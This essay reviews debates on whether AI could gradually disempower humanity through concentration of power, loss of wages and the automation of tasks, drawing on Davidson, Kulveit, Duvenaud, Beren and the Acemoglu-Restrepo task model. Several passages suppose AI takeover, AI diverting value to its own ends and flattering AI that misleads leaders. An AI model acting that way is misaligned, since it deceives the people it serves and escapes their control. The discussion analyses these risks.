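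"AI as Normal Technology" lists many likely harms, including mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, the decline of the free press and authoritarian surveillance. It describes their cause as people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, which is close to the account of disempowerment by AI without goals. It judges such harms "unlikely to be existential", but offers little argument for this beyond the precedent of the industrial revolution. The essay does say that it states a worldview and doesn't try to defend a proposition.

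More importantly, the essay leaves out military AI, where competitive pressure may be strongest, and doesn't look beyond the first few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who might usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and Kulveit and colleagues are largely concerned with that later period.

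In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected some misreadings of their thesis. They had not meant that AI's effects would be mild or predictable, and they noted that the harms of AI companions had surprised most observers. They also had not predicted that AI would stop improving. They had argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in institutions and law, and that a system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They acknowledged that the thesis might be wrong, that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself, and that if it was wrong, it would probably be entirely wrong.

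The discontinuity view depends on what happens to the limits outside the technology, and AI can still affect those limits. For example, a law may require a human buyer. Improving the ordering software does not repeal that law, but the owners who use the software can lobby for repeal, and they will want to do so more as the software gets better.

### Older inhuman systems

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argue that the industrial revolution already did most of what people now fear from AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies because they rearrange relations among people. All of them make a complicated world manageable by discarding information. A price leaves out nearly everything about how a product was made, and a census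 category leaves out nearly everything about a person. Farrell and Shalizi call this simplification coarse-graining and stress that it usually favours some people over others.

Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders created a national market by sorting grain into a few grades, so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. All honest traders gained, but the owners of the grain elevators gained more, because they could mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to protest against a system that looked merely technical. People who lose out to AI systems may have the same difficulty.

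In Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) the comparison is more lurid. Farrell quotes a 2010 essay by Shalizi, who argued that the "singularity", the point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition, had already happened in the long nineteenth century. It had created vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely the market and modern bureaucracy, which constantly expand and are indifferent to the people inside them. Shalizi hesitated over how to describe this expansion and settled on "drive", because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human. In 2023 the two wrote that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries". (Shoggoths are the shapeless servants in an H. P. Lovecraft story that rebel against their masters, and AI engineers use the word as a nickname for language models.)

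Kulveit and colleagues make a very similar diagnosis but disagree about what AI changes. Farrell describes Lovecraft's monsters as shadows of "the unliving systems that run on human beings and determine their lives". On the discontinuity view, "run on human beings" is the important part, because no market or ministry has yet been able to do without people. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if one could.

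Farrell and Shalizi doubt that bureaucracies will ever be able to do without human officials. Much of what officials do is trade off goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, for instance, the US War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians. No calculation gives the right answer to such a question, and officials at every level keep revising both the goals and the means. Software that optimises a target doesn't help when people disagree about the target. AI also tends to handle unusual cases badly, since developers train it to do well on average. A human official who meets a strange case may rethink the rule, whereas a program may apply it with unjustified confidence.

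That is a good argument that AI would not govern objectively, but a weaker one that governments will keep their officials. If no correct answer exists, the officials don't have it either, and a minister may accept the software's answer because it is quicker and cheaper. Farrell and Shalizi themselves give an example of officials being replaced before AI can do their jobs. After the 2024 US election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal administration, whether firing many experts would endanger national security. The person said it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

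### Whether people had control to lose

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, July 2025) discusses ways in which people could permanently lose influence even if they could switch the AI systems off. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that "disempowerment" implies a loss of control that people now have, and that nobody had said what this control was. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to turn off a data centre, they couldn't reliably make that happen, and even a large majority couldn't do it quickly. Critics could therefore reasonably say that the problem is old, and that AI worsens it only to the extent that it concentrates wealth and power.

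A second commenter thought that AI had been making the problem worse in recent years. This commenter grouped AI with earlier technologies, such as algorithmic trading and marketing, that help turn money into influence by processing information and modeling people. Duvenaud would stress the moment when people become redundant, but the commenter saw gradual disempowerment as mostly a continuation of existing trends. On this view, the lack of a sharp break is not reassuring, because none should be expected.

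A third commenter defended the ordinary view of democracy, arguing that a supermajority of American voters who cared enough could get Congress to pass a law, and that laws can do a lot. When majorities fail, the commenter argued, it is usually because other people have more power, which is evidence of inequality among people but little evidence about the power of humanity as a whole. The first commenter replied that power could still shift quickly to superintelligent AI. That reply doesn't support the agentless version, because it assumes AI that can hold power.

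The data-centre test is too strict, because influence comes in degrees. A majority that can't close a data centre this month may be able to replace the government in three years. People have also had influence without formal control. Most British mill workers had no vote in 1842, but several hundred thousand workers went on strike that summer, and employers and ministers had to respond. Most people never controlled the economy, but they could still lose what influence they had, and those who began with little can lose less before they have none.

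### What a precedent can prove

A danger can have precedents and still be serious. Farrell and Shalizi mention the famine in Maoist China, in which provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Every part of that mechanism was familiar, since officials everywhere inflate their statistics when their careers depend on them, and it required no new technology. The third step of the continuity view's argument is correct that such harms have precedents, but the word "remedies" makes those precedents sound milder than they were.

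The fourth step, that no technology has yet ended human control, is true, but it would remain true right up until the first one did. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how reassuring such a record is. If something has happened in none of n similar cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at 1/(n + 2). Economic historians have counted about two dozen general-purpose technologies since the domestication of plants, among them writing, steam power and electricity. With n = 24, the chance is 1 in 26, or nearly four per cent. The rule assumes that the cases are alike, which the two sides dispute, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk from AI. But even if AI is like the earlier technologies, two dozen cases without a loss of human control leave some doubt about the next one.

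The record is much less reassuring because the recoveries depended on other jobs and the power to strike, both of which AI might remove. People with jobs also provided much of the money for the remedies. By Butterick's figures, the US government got 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes in 2023 and another 36 per cent from payroll taxes. If AI left 30 per cent of the workforce unemployed, revenue would fall just as demand for benefits rose.

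None of this makes recovery impossible. A government could tax profits and capital instead of wages, and societies have replaced failing remedies before. England's parishes, which had supported the poor since Elizabethan times, couldn't cope with industrial unemployment, and in 1911 Parliament introduced national insurance. But national insurance relied on weekly contributions from workers and their employers, so it too depended on most people having jobs.

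## The case that what remains is power in fewer human hands

If people stopped earning wages, the income from production would go to the people who owned the software and the data centres. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, raised this objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He concluded that the convincing versions of their argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some people. He thought everyone could conceivably lose power even after engineers had solved alignment, but guessed that this was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He called his notes "very rough" and gave no calculation for this estimate.

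### Owners, audiences and leaders

Davidson accepts that human wages could disappear, but a small fraction of people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Competition doesn't obviously change this, because an owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let AI make as much money as possible, unsupervised, and still own the proceeds. Davidson also discusses AI systems that earn wages of their own. He argues that people could tax those wages, and that cheap copying would in any case push them down to the cost of running the AI, though neither argument is needed if the AI has no goals.

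On culture, Davidson grants that AI may produce most of what people read and watch. But people would still be paying for it, so producers would have to please them. Some products would exploit psychological weaknesses, as some already do. Davidson expects the people who fall for them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. He doesn't claim this settles the matter. The argument also leaves open which people producers would have to please, and that could be a very small audience if a few thousand owners had nearly all the money.

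Davidson agrees that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed, but he doubts that the people at the top would also lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. If those people had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

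Repetition helps because a leader who breaks an agreement can be punished later. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race, and a leader who breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year. That leader gains an extra 2 at once but loses 2 in every later year, because both then race. Holding back is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If one year's lead is enough to win for good, however, there are no later years in which to punish the leader who broke the agreement. Davidson's optimism is therefore more plausible for trade than for weapons.

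Davidson thinks power could become concentrated without a coup. Elites might let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, and everyone else would lose power without anyone having set out to take it. He finds this much more plausible than everyone losing power, elites included, and considers it a real risk.

He also thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process leaves time to respond and AI could help with the response. He thinks work on coups is different, because a coup may be too late to stop once it is visible. Waiting is reasonable if everyone stands to lose, including the people with the power to act, but it is worse advice if power is concentrating. In that case, workers notice the problem when they lose their jobs, and by then they can no longer strike. The owners could still act, but they have little reason to because they are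 doing well.

### What a pensioner can lose

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People in Britain and the United States tend to think their property rights are very stable, he said, but if everyone lived on dividends or on taxes paid by AI companies, much more would depend on the state's continued goodwill. This puzzled Davidson, who answered that property already depends completely on the state and asked why that dependence would grow once income came from capital instead of wages.

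Duvenaud, answering for Kulveit, said that a pensioner who loses their pension might starve, while someone who loses their savings but can still work will not. Wages limit the damage that a single theft, default or bout of inflation can do. Without them, one such loss could ruin a household even after fifty years of secure property rights.

This is a good answer to Davidson's question, and it doesn't depend on AI having goals. But whoever takes the pension then controls the money, whether that is a fraudster or the ministers of a government that confiscates savings. Duvenaud's example of the pensioner therefore shows how most people could lose everything, but not how everyone could.

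Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing a new vote on benefits every year. A later government could still repeal the law or seize the funds, but politicians usually find it harder to take away property that people already hold than to leave a benefit out of next year's budget.

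### Shares in the AI companies

Most people own little capital, and for a long time they could not buy the fastest-growing kind. In the same exchange, Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with the help of an AI adviser. One participant replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would therefore favour people who can legally invest, which would still concentrate ownership of capital.

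Two of those three companies are now publicly traded. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion that November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had filed confidential papers for a listing, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

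But Anthropic was already worth $1.5 trillion on the first day the public could buy its shares, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). For a new shareholder to make ten times their money, the company would have to be worth $15 trillion, roughly half the yearly output of the American economy. Duvenaud's statement is out of date, but he is still right that the law kept nearly everyone from investing while the company was making its largest proportional gains.

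The shares also carry very little control. As Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, public shareholders together can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, however many shares they own. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with the other 50.1 per cent. Another single share lets a trust elect most of the board. Neither share carries any right to profits. According to the company's filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Such arrangements are becoming common. In 2025, 41 per cent of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

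This is a clear case of ownership without control, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear for humanity as a whole. But seven founders and a handful of trustees do have control, so the arrangement fits the concentration view almost perfectly. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the split among the public's votes.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI could make existing inequality permanent. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get richer by working. Giving everyone equally good AI investment advice would not close the gap, because all capital would grow at the same rate. At 30 per cent a year for twenty years, £1,000 becomes about £190,000 and £1 million becomes about £190 million, so the richer investor still has a thousand times as much.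 People with no capital gain nothing at any rate of return. In practice the gap would probably widen, because a person with £1,000 and no wages has to spend it on food.

### Aristocrats and their heirs

Owning most capital today may not be enough to secure most of it in the future. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) compares humanity's prospects with those of the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, in some cases peacefully.

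Beren gives five reasons, and three of them apply even if AI has no goals. New kinds of capital appeared, and a factory could earn far more than a field. Spreading one's money across the whole economy didn't solve this problem, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in. Owners of a business also usually know much less about it than its managers do, so they can often do little more than prevent the worst abuses.

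The other two reasons concern gains that existing owners fail to capture. Owners can't charge every user of their capital the most that user would pay, so some of the gains go to newcomers, who reinvest them. If the original owners lose one per cent of their share in each round of investment, half of it is left after 69 rounds, while at 50 per cent per round, less than a thousandth is left after ten. Beren suspects that incumbents have historically kept less than half of the new value, and expects faster growth to shorten the rounds.

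In Beren's account, much of what leaks away from the old owners goes to independent AI agents that build up their own capital. Without such agents, it would go to founders, managers and lucky investors, so humans would still hold 100 per cent even as the old owners' share shrank. Beren's remedy is to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves, and to keep long-term agency in human hands. The agentless version assumes that this remedy has already succeeded.

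LessWrong commenters also disputed the history in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. One objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about two per cent of its population, and few of their descendants can live on rent from land. Britain's titled nobility was unusually small, with only 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, not counting their families.

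In the 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud also used the English aristocracy as an example. He said that, as far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. This understates how many aristocrats shared in that growth. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. One LessWrong participant argued that aristocrats were individuals with separate interests, and that those who became industrialists gained from a change that weakened their class.

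Another participant identified what I think is the crucial difference. If AI reliably serves its owners, they are like aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital and also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Real aristocrats didn't have this, because the engineer who managed a duke's mine could save his salary, leave and become a competitor, which software without goals will never do.

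The idle rich are a simpler counterexample to the claim that people keep power only by being useful. Many heirs contribute no work and little thought but still control large fortunes, because they can pay competent people to manage the money and dismiss those who do it badly.

Some idle heirs lost their fortunes, and we no longer count them among the rich. Those who kept their fortunes live in societies where almost everyone else works, and where police officers, judges and accountants protect everybody's property, including theirs. So idle heirs show that a person can keep control without being needed, but not that a whole population could. If machines without goals protected that property instead, the heirs would depend on another person, whoever gave the machines their orders.

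### How kings lost their power

Formal power can last long after real power has gone. Duvenaud asked in the interview how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. In the replies to Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. Early kings could strongly influence those taxes and spend the revenue. The present king can do neither, although the authority still collects the money in his name. Humanity could similarly become the nominal owner of an economy it no longer directs.

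One participant in the exchange objected that this process was far from gentle. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again and lost the crown to a king who gave up most of the royal powers. The American colonies broke away in a violent revolution, and Louis XVI was beheaded in France. Only then could the British Parliament politely ask its monarchs for their remaining powers, and the monarchs had good reason to agree. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and others then surrendering peacefully, which is the ordinary takeover scenario rather than gradual disempowerment.

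The same participant thought that culture also played a part. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were commoners too, and kings and nobles read them. The French court read Voltaire despite his opinions because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI that produced all the most engaging writing might likewise persuade people to give up power. But wit was scarce in the eighteenth century and might not be in an economy full of AI. Even if supporters of human control paid for only one per cent of the content, that content could be about as engaging as the rest, and readers might prefer it.

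A third explanation was that the king's job had changed. Medieval kings depended on powerful lords, who put up with them because the royal court settled disputes that might otherwise have led to war. When kings later acquired something closer to absolute power, they no longer served the purpose that had been the reason for having them. This explanation is the most favourable to Kulveit and Duvenaud, because it makes a king's survival depend on his usefulness to other people.

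In all three explanations, people wanted the king's power and got it. Parliament took control of the customs revenue, and ministers still decide how to spend it. This history is good evidence that a formal owner can lose control, and that people who depend on someone else's protection should worry. But it gives little support to the idea that control can pass to nobody, and without that idea, the agentless version of gradual disempowerment describes only power concentrating in fewer human hands.

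### When leaders can't steer either

Kulveit replies that leaders have less control than Davidson assumes. The nominal head of a large company or state often serves it more than they control it, and AI that works for an institution would put the institution's interests above its leaders'. Kulveit describes a dilemma for the United States. If the government's AI serves the state, officials may end up approving the AI's decisions without scrutiny. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes something close to a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

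Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions, and why AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Both questions are harder to answer if the AI has no goals, since it would not resist new instructions. But the officials would have to know that something needed changing, and Davidson's case relies heavily on truthful advisers to tell them. Duvenaud replied that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers, even when better ones are available.

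Davidson tried to make the opposing case himself, in two versions. In the first, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries deploy AI that doesn't seek power but has preferences of its own. People come to think it is fine for AI to pursue those preferences, and owners who want to stay competitive must use AI systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value to the systems' own ends. Davidson found this coherent, but it doesn't apply to software without goals, which has no ends of its own to divert value to.

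The second version assumes that engineers have solved alignment, and most of it does not require the machines to have goals. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political allies, so companies sell it and avoid selling truthful AI that would make the companies look bad. Governments want advice that justifies competing harder. Eventually the companies believe their own marketing, and even their owners and staff have no truthful system to consult, so nobody is warned when a disaster approaches. A few people who still care about the truth can keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share may be under one per cent, and they can be outvoted on what happens to the rest.

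Davidson found this "more convincing than I expected", though still not very likely. AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check its answers, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for their own use, and a company could run one internally without selling it. I think these are good reasons to doubt that every leader would be deceived at once, but weaker reasons to expect leaders to act on unwelcome advice. A minister with access to both a truthful system and a flattering one may prefer the flattering one.

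Kulveit objected that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed when culture largely creates them, so a paying audience does not control what it will want next year. As an example, Kulveit claimed that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous political accounts for small payments influence American debate, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI that produces culture. Duvenaud replied that this is little comfort, because people already produce clickbait for money, and companies owned by shareholders would compete to make more of it. People may then own everything and still get a result that none of them would have chosen.

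David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that even well-informed leaders might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards and do as it pleases. Competition would then put pressure on their rivals to accept similar terms. This bargain assumes that AI has goals, so it does not apply to disempowerment by AI without them. Krueger's other reason still applies, because leaders who could all gain from an agreement would have to divide the gains, and there may be no division that they all consider fair.

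### What separates inequality from the loss of control by everyone

Full automation could produce more extreme inequality than any earlier form of capitalism did. Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, summarises a critique that owners dominate others in two ways: they control other people's labour, and people without property must work for them to survive. If machines did all the work, owners would have no labour to control, but people without property would be much worse off because they could no longer survive by working for owners.

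Power in fewer human hands would mean disempowerment for most of humanity, but some people would still decide what happened. A practical test is whether anyone could find out where the economy or the state was heading, change its course, and remain able to do so again. Seven founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes can plausibly pass this test at their own company. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Without such a seizure, everyone could fail the test only if those in charge were deceived, were locked in by rules that nobody could change, or faced ruin whenever they tried to change course.

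The likelihood of ruin depends on how much growth people must give up to stay in control. Suppose two AI companies are the same size, and one grows by 30 per cent a year with no human checks. The other pauses for a month to build a reliable way for its owners to understand and redirect the business, then grows at the same rate. This second company keeps about 49.5 per cent of their combined size. If checks instead reduce its annual growth to 29 per cent, it still has about 40 per cent after fifty years. If they reduce its growth to 20 per cent, it has only 8 per cent after thirty years.

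Davidson's view holds up well in the first case and fairly well in the second. In the third, owners who insist on control fall far behind their rival, and they lose everything if the larger company can destroy theirs. Even then, the owners of the unchecked company could restore the checks. Software without goals would not resist, and a company that is already far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. The owners would lose control for good only if, by that time, nobody understood the business well enough to redirect it, or if another rival was always close behind.

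## Why automation has not yet ended the demand for human work

After more than two centuries of machinery, most households in rich countries still live mainly on what they earn, whereas the arguments about owners and pensioners assume that most people no longer earn wages. The layoff model described earlier uses a single number for the fraction of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace, and doesn't explain where the new jobs come from. The most widely used explanation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a range of tasks and work out whether a person or a machine does each one.

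### A range of tasks with a moving boundary

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) places the tasks that production requires on a scale from N − 1 to N. The higher a task is on the scale, the better people are at it compared with machines. Moving boxes might be near the bottom, and settling a dispute with a supplier near the top. Machines do the tasks below a boundary, B, and people do the tasks above it.

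A firm gives a task to a machine only if a machine can do it and costs less than a person. If the wage is £20 an hour and a person can check four invoices in that time, a machine has to check an invoice for less than £5. Firms therefore automate more tasks when engineers extend what machines can do. They can also automate more without any new invention, if wages rise or machines get cheaper.

Automation raises B (the displacement effect), and the invention of new tasks raises N (the reinstatement effect). Each new task enters at the top of the scale, where people have the greatest advantage, and makes the task at the bottom obsolete, so the scale stays the same length.

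In the simplest version of the model, the economy spends the same amount on every task. The labour share is then the part of the scale above the boundary, N − B, and total wages equal output multiplied by that share. For small changes,

growth in total wages ≈ growth in output − ΔB/(N − B) + ΔN/(N − B).

The first term is the productivity effect. Cheaper production makes the economy richer, and people spend some of the gain on things that still need human work. The second term is displacement and the third is reinstatement. When Acemoglu and Restrepo apply this to real economies in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they add two terms, one for shifts in spending between industries and one for changes in the relative prices of labour and machines.

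Suppose a small economy produces £1 billion a year through 100 tasks of equal value, and machines do 40 of them. Machines then take over ten more. Later, ten new tasks appear that only people can do, and ten old machine tasks become obsolete. Each of these two steps raises output by £50 million.

| Stage | Tasks for people | Output (£m) | Labour share | Total wages (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
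| After automation | 50 | 1,050 | 50% | 525 |
| After the new tasks | 60 | 1,100 | 60% | 660 |

In the first step output rises by 5 per cent, but the labour share falls by a sixth, so total wages fall by an eighth. Output would have had to rise by 20 per cent to keep total wages unchanged. Automation that raises output only slightly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology, can therefore be worse for workers than automation that raises it a lot. For example, a self-checkout that barely saves a supermarket any money still takes work from cashiers, and it makes nobody much richer.

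After the second step the labour share is back at 60 per cent and wages are 10 per cent higher than at the start. As with the hand weavers, those wages may go to different people, and the two steps may be decades apart.

The arithmetic does not guarantee that the second step follows the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that it can follow because automation tends to raise productivity more than wages. Labour then becomes cheap relative to what it can produce, so inventors can profit more from creating new tasks for workers and less from automating the tasks workers still do. If this incentive is strong enough, B and N rise at the same pace and the labour share stays roughly constant for as long as the economy grows.

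The creation of new work for people may not be enough to offset automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) caution in a short brief that there is "no guarantee" that it will be. Their full paper, which has the same title, sets out the model that economists most often use to explain why work has survived. In that model, if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, inventing new work for people stops being worthwhile, and the economy ends up automating every task.

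### New job titles since 1940

Measuring how much new work has appeared requires a list of the old work, and the US Census Bureau has kept one more or less by accident. People describe their jobs on the census in their own words, and coders assign each answer to an occupation using an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When coders keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, their managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. The bureau added "Airplane designer" to the index in 1950.

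In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index up to 2018. They matched the titles by computer, then removed by hand those that only reworded existing ones. "Software applications developer" didn't count because "Software developer" was already there. Titles that counted as new include "Mental-health counselor" (1970), "Artificial intelligence specialist" (2000) and "Sommelier" (2010).

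The bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimated it. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, they assumed that 30 per cent of its workers held new titles. By this method, about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added to the index since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

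This doesn't mean that most Americans do work nobody did in 1940. Restaurants employed people who knew about wine long before 2010, and an electrician who installs solar panels is still an electrician. As Autor and colleagues point out, a new title often marks a new specialty within old work, or a niche that has grown large enough to notice. A specialty that customers will pay for separately is still additional work for people, so this is less of a problem for the task model than it might seem. The assumption that new titles have as many workers on average as old ones is shakier. In the full records of the 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more workers, but less than proportionately, which would make 60 per cent too high. An earlier check on data from 1971 suggested instead that new titles had more workers than old ones.

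Autor and colleagues also studied what makes new job titles appear. They compared the text of every US patent for an invention issued since 1920 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what it produces, and with an official description of its workers' tasks. A patent for strengthening fingernails resembles what nail technicians produce, so it counts as augmenting their work. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembles the tasks of mail handlers, so it counts as automating their work.

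New job titles appeared about 2 per cent faster over a decade in occupations with 10 per cent more augmenting patents. Automating patents made no clear difference to this rate once Autor and colleagues accounted for augmenting ones. In their causal estimates, 10 per cent more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 per cent over a decade, while 10 per cent more automating patents lowered it by about 0.42 per cent.

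Automation does not seem to create new work in the occupations it affects. New work comes from inventions that make people's output more valuable, and from rising demand, such as an ageing population's demand for care. Historically, this distinction mattered less because the same occupations tended to get both automating inventions and ones that made workers' output more valuable. If a technology mostly automated work, the price mechanism in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model could still produce new tasks elsewhere in the economy, but displaced workers would have to change occupations to do them.

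### Why other estimates are lower

Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, devised the method of comparing lists of job titles, and his figures look far smaller. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2009) estimated that 8.5 per cent of American workers in 1980 did work not listed in the 1965 catalogue. The figure was 8.2 per cent for 1990, compared with the 1977 catalogue, and 4.4 per cent for 2000, compared with the 1990 catalogue.

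Most of the gap arises because Lin counted the job titles that were new in a period of ten to fourteen years, whereas Autor and colleagues counted all those added in nearly eighty. If new titles account for 11 per cent of employment in each decade and draw workers evenly from all the older ones, after eight decades about 61 per cent of workers hold titles that did not exist at the start. At 6 per cent a decade, which is close to Lin's average, the total would be about 39 per cent.

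The rest of the gap comes from differences in sources and dates. Lin used a different catalogue for the first two comparisons, the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and excluded 310 titles in the 1991 edition that looked new but were only old ones the department had renamed or recoded. Lin's figures also leave out the 1940s. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, took decade-by-decade figures from Autor and colleagues' data and found that titles added in the 1940s accounted for 26.7 per cent of employment in 1950. Part of that share is an artefact of the bureau reorganising its index in those years.

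The two sets of figures differ in trend as well as level. The share of employment in recently added titles tripled from 3.8 per cent in 1990 to 11.4 per cent in 2000 in Autor and colleagues' data, but roughly halved in Lin's. The periods don't match exactly, and Lin warns against comparing one decade's figure with another's. The long-run finding, that a large part of today's employment is in kinds of work the 1940 index did not list, is fairly secure, but these data don't support claims that the creation of new work has recently sped up or slowed down.

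### Displacement has been ahead since the late 1980s

The Census Bureau rarely removes a job title when the job dies out, so counting titles doesn't show whether new work has kept up with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead used the labour share of each American industry. They estimated how much of the change in an industry's labour share came from changes in the prices of labour and machines, and attributed the rest to changes in whether people or machines did the tasks. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

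Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year, and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70 per cent a year, accelerating most in manufacturing, while reinstatement fell to about 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, so there was less new spending to make up the difference.

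These estimates are inferred from a remainder, which can also include anything else that lowers the labour share. If firms in an industry gained the power to charge higher prices, their profits would rise relative to wages, and the method could count this as displacement. It also understates both effects wherever an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years. But Autor and colleagues found something similar with different data. In their estimates, automation patents reduced employment more after 1980 than before, while augmentation patents did not increase it any more than they had earlier. They add that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

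Automation has removed work faster than new work has replaced it, but the net loss has been slow. At 0.35 per cent a year, the labour share would take almost two hundred years to halve. Nothing that happened before 2017 looks like the start of an economy without workers, and to that extent the figures support the continuity view. They fit less well with the idea that new work always keeps pace with automation, since for thirty years it replaced only about half of what automation took away.

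It is too early to tell from payroll data whether AI is raising or lowering the demand for human work. Esposito and Zhang compared American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that those more exposed to language models were losing and creating jobs at rates no different from the rest. They acknowledge that their model predicts this result at the present pace of adoption, but that they would also see it if AI had no effect on payrolls. New work may be especially hard to spot early, because much of it begins in new firms. By 1998, American companies that had first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of everyone on a payroll, while employment in the older companies had fallen by 5.7 million.

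### The condition behind the record

New tasks could only keep people in work if people could do them and machines could not yet do them as cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume this in their model, where new tasks enter at the top of the model's scale of tasks, which is by definition where people do best.

In the twentieth century, it was sensible to assume that new tasks would go to people. A person could start a new job after a few weeks of instruction, but engineers usually needed years to build a machine for it, and could hardly begin until somebody had done the job often enough to describe it. People could therefore do almost every new task before machines could. By the time engineers had automated one, there were other new tasks for people to move to.

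In the small economy in the table, total wages depend on whether people get the new tasks. If all ten go straight to machines, output still reaches £1,100 million, but people do only 50 tasks and earn £550 million in total. Wages are then 8 per cent lower than at the start, although output is 10 per cent higher. If machines go on taking over ten tasks at a time and people get none of the new ones, people will have no tasks left after five more rounds.

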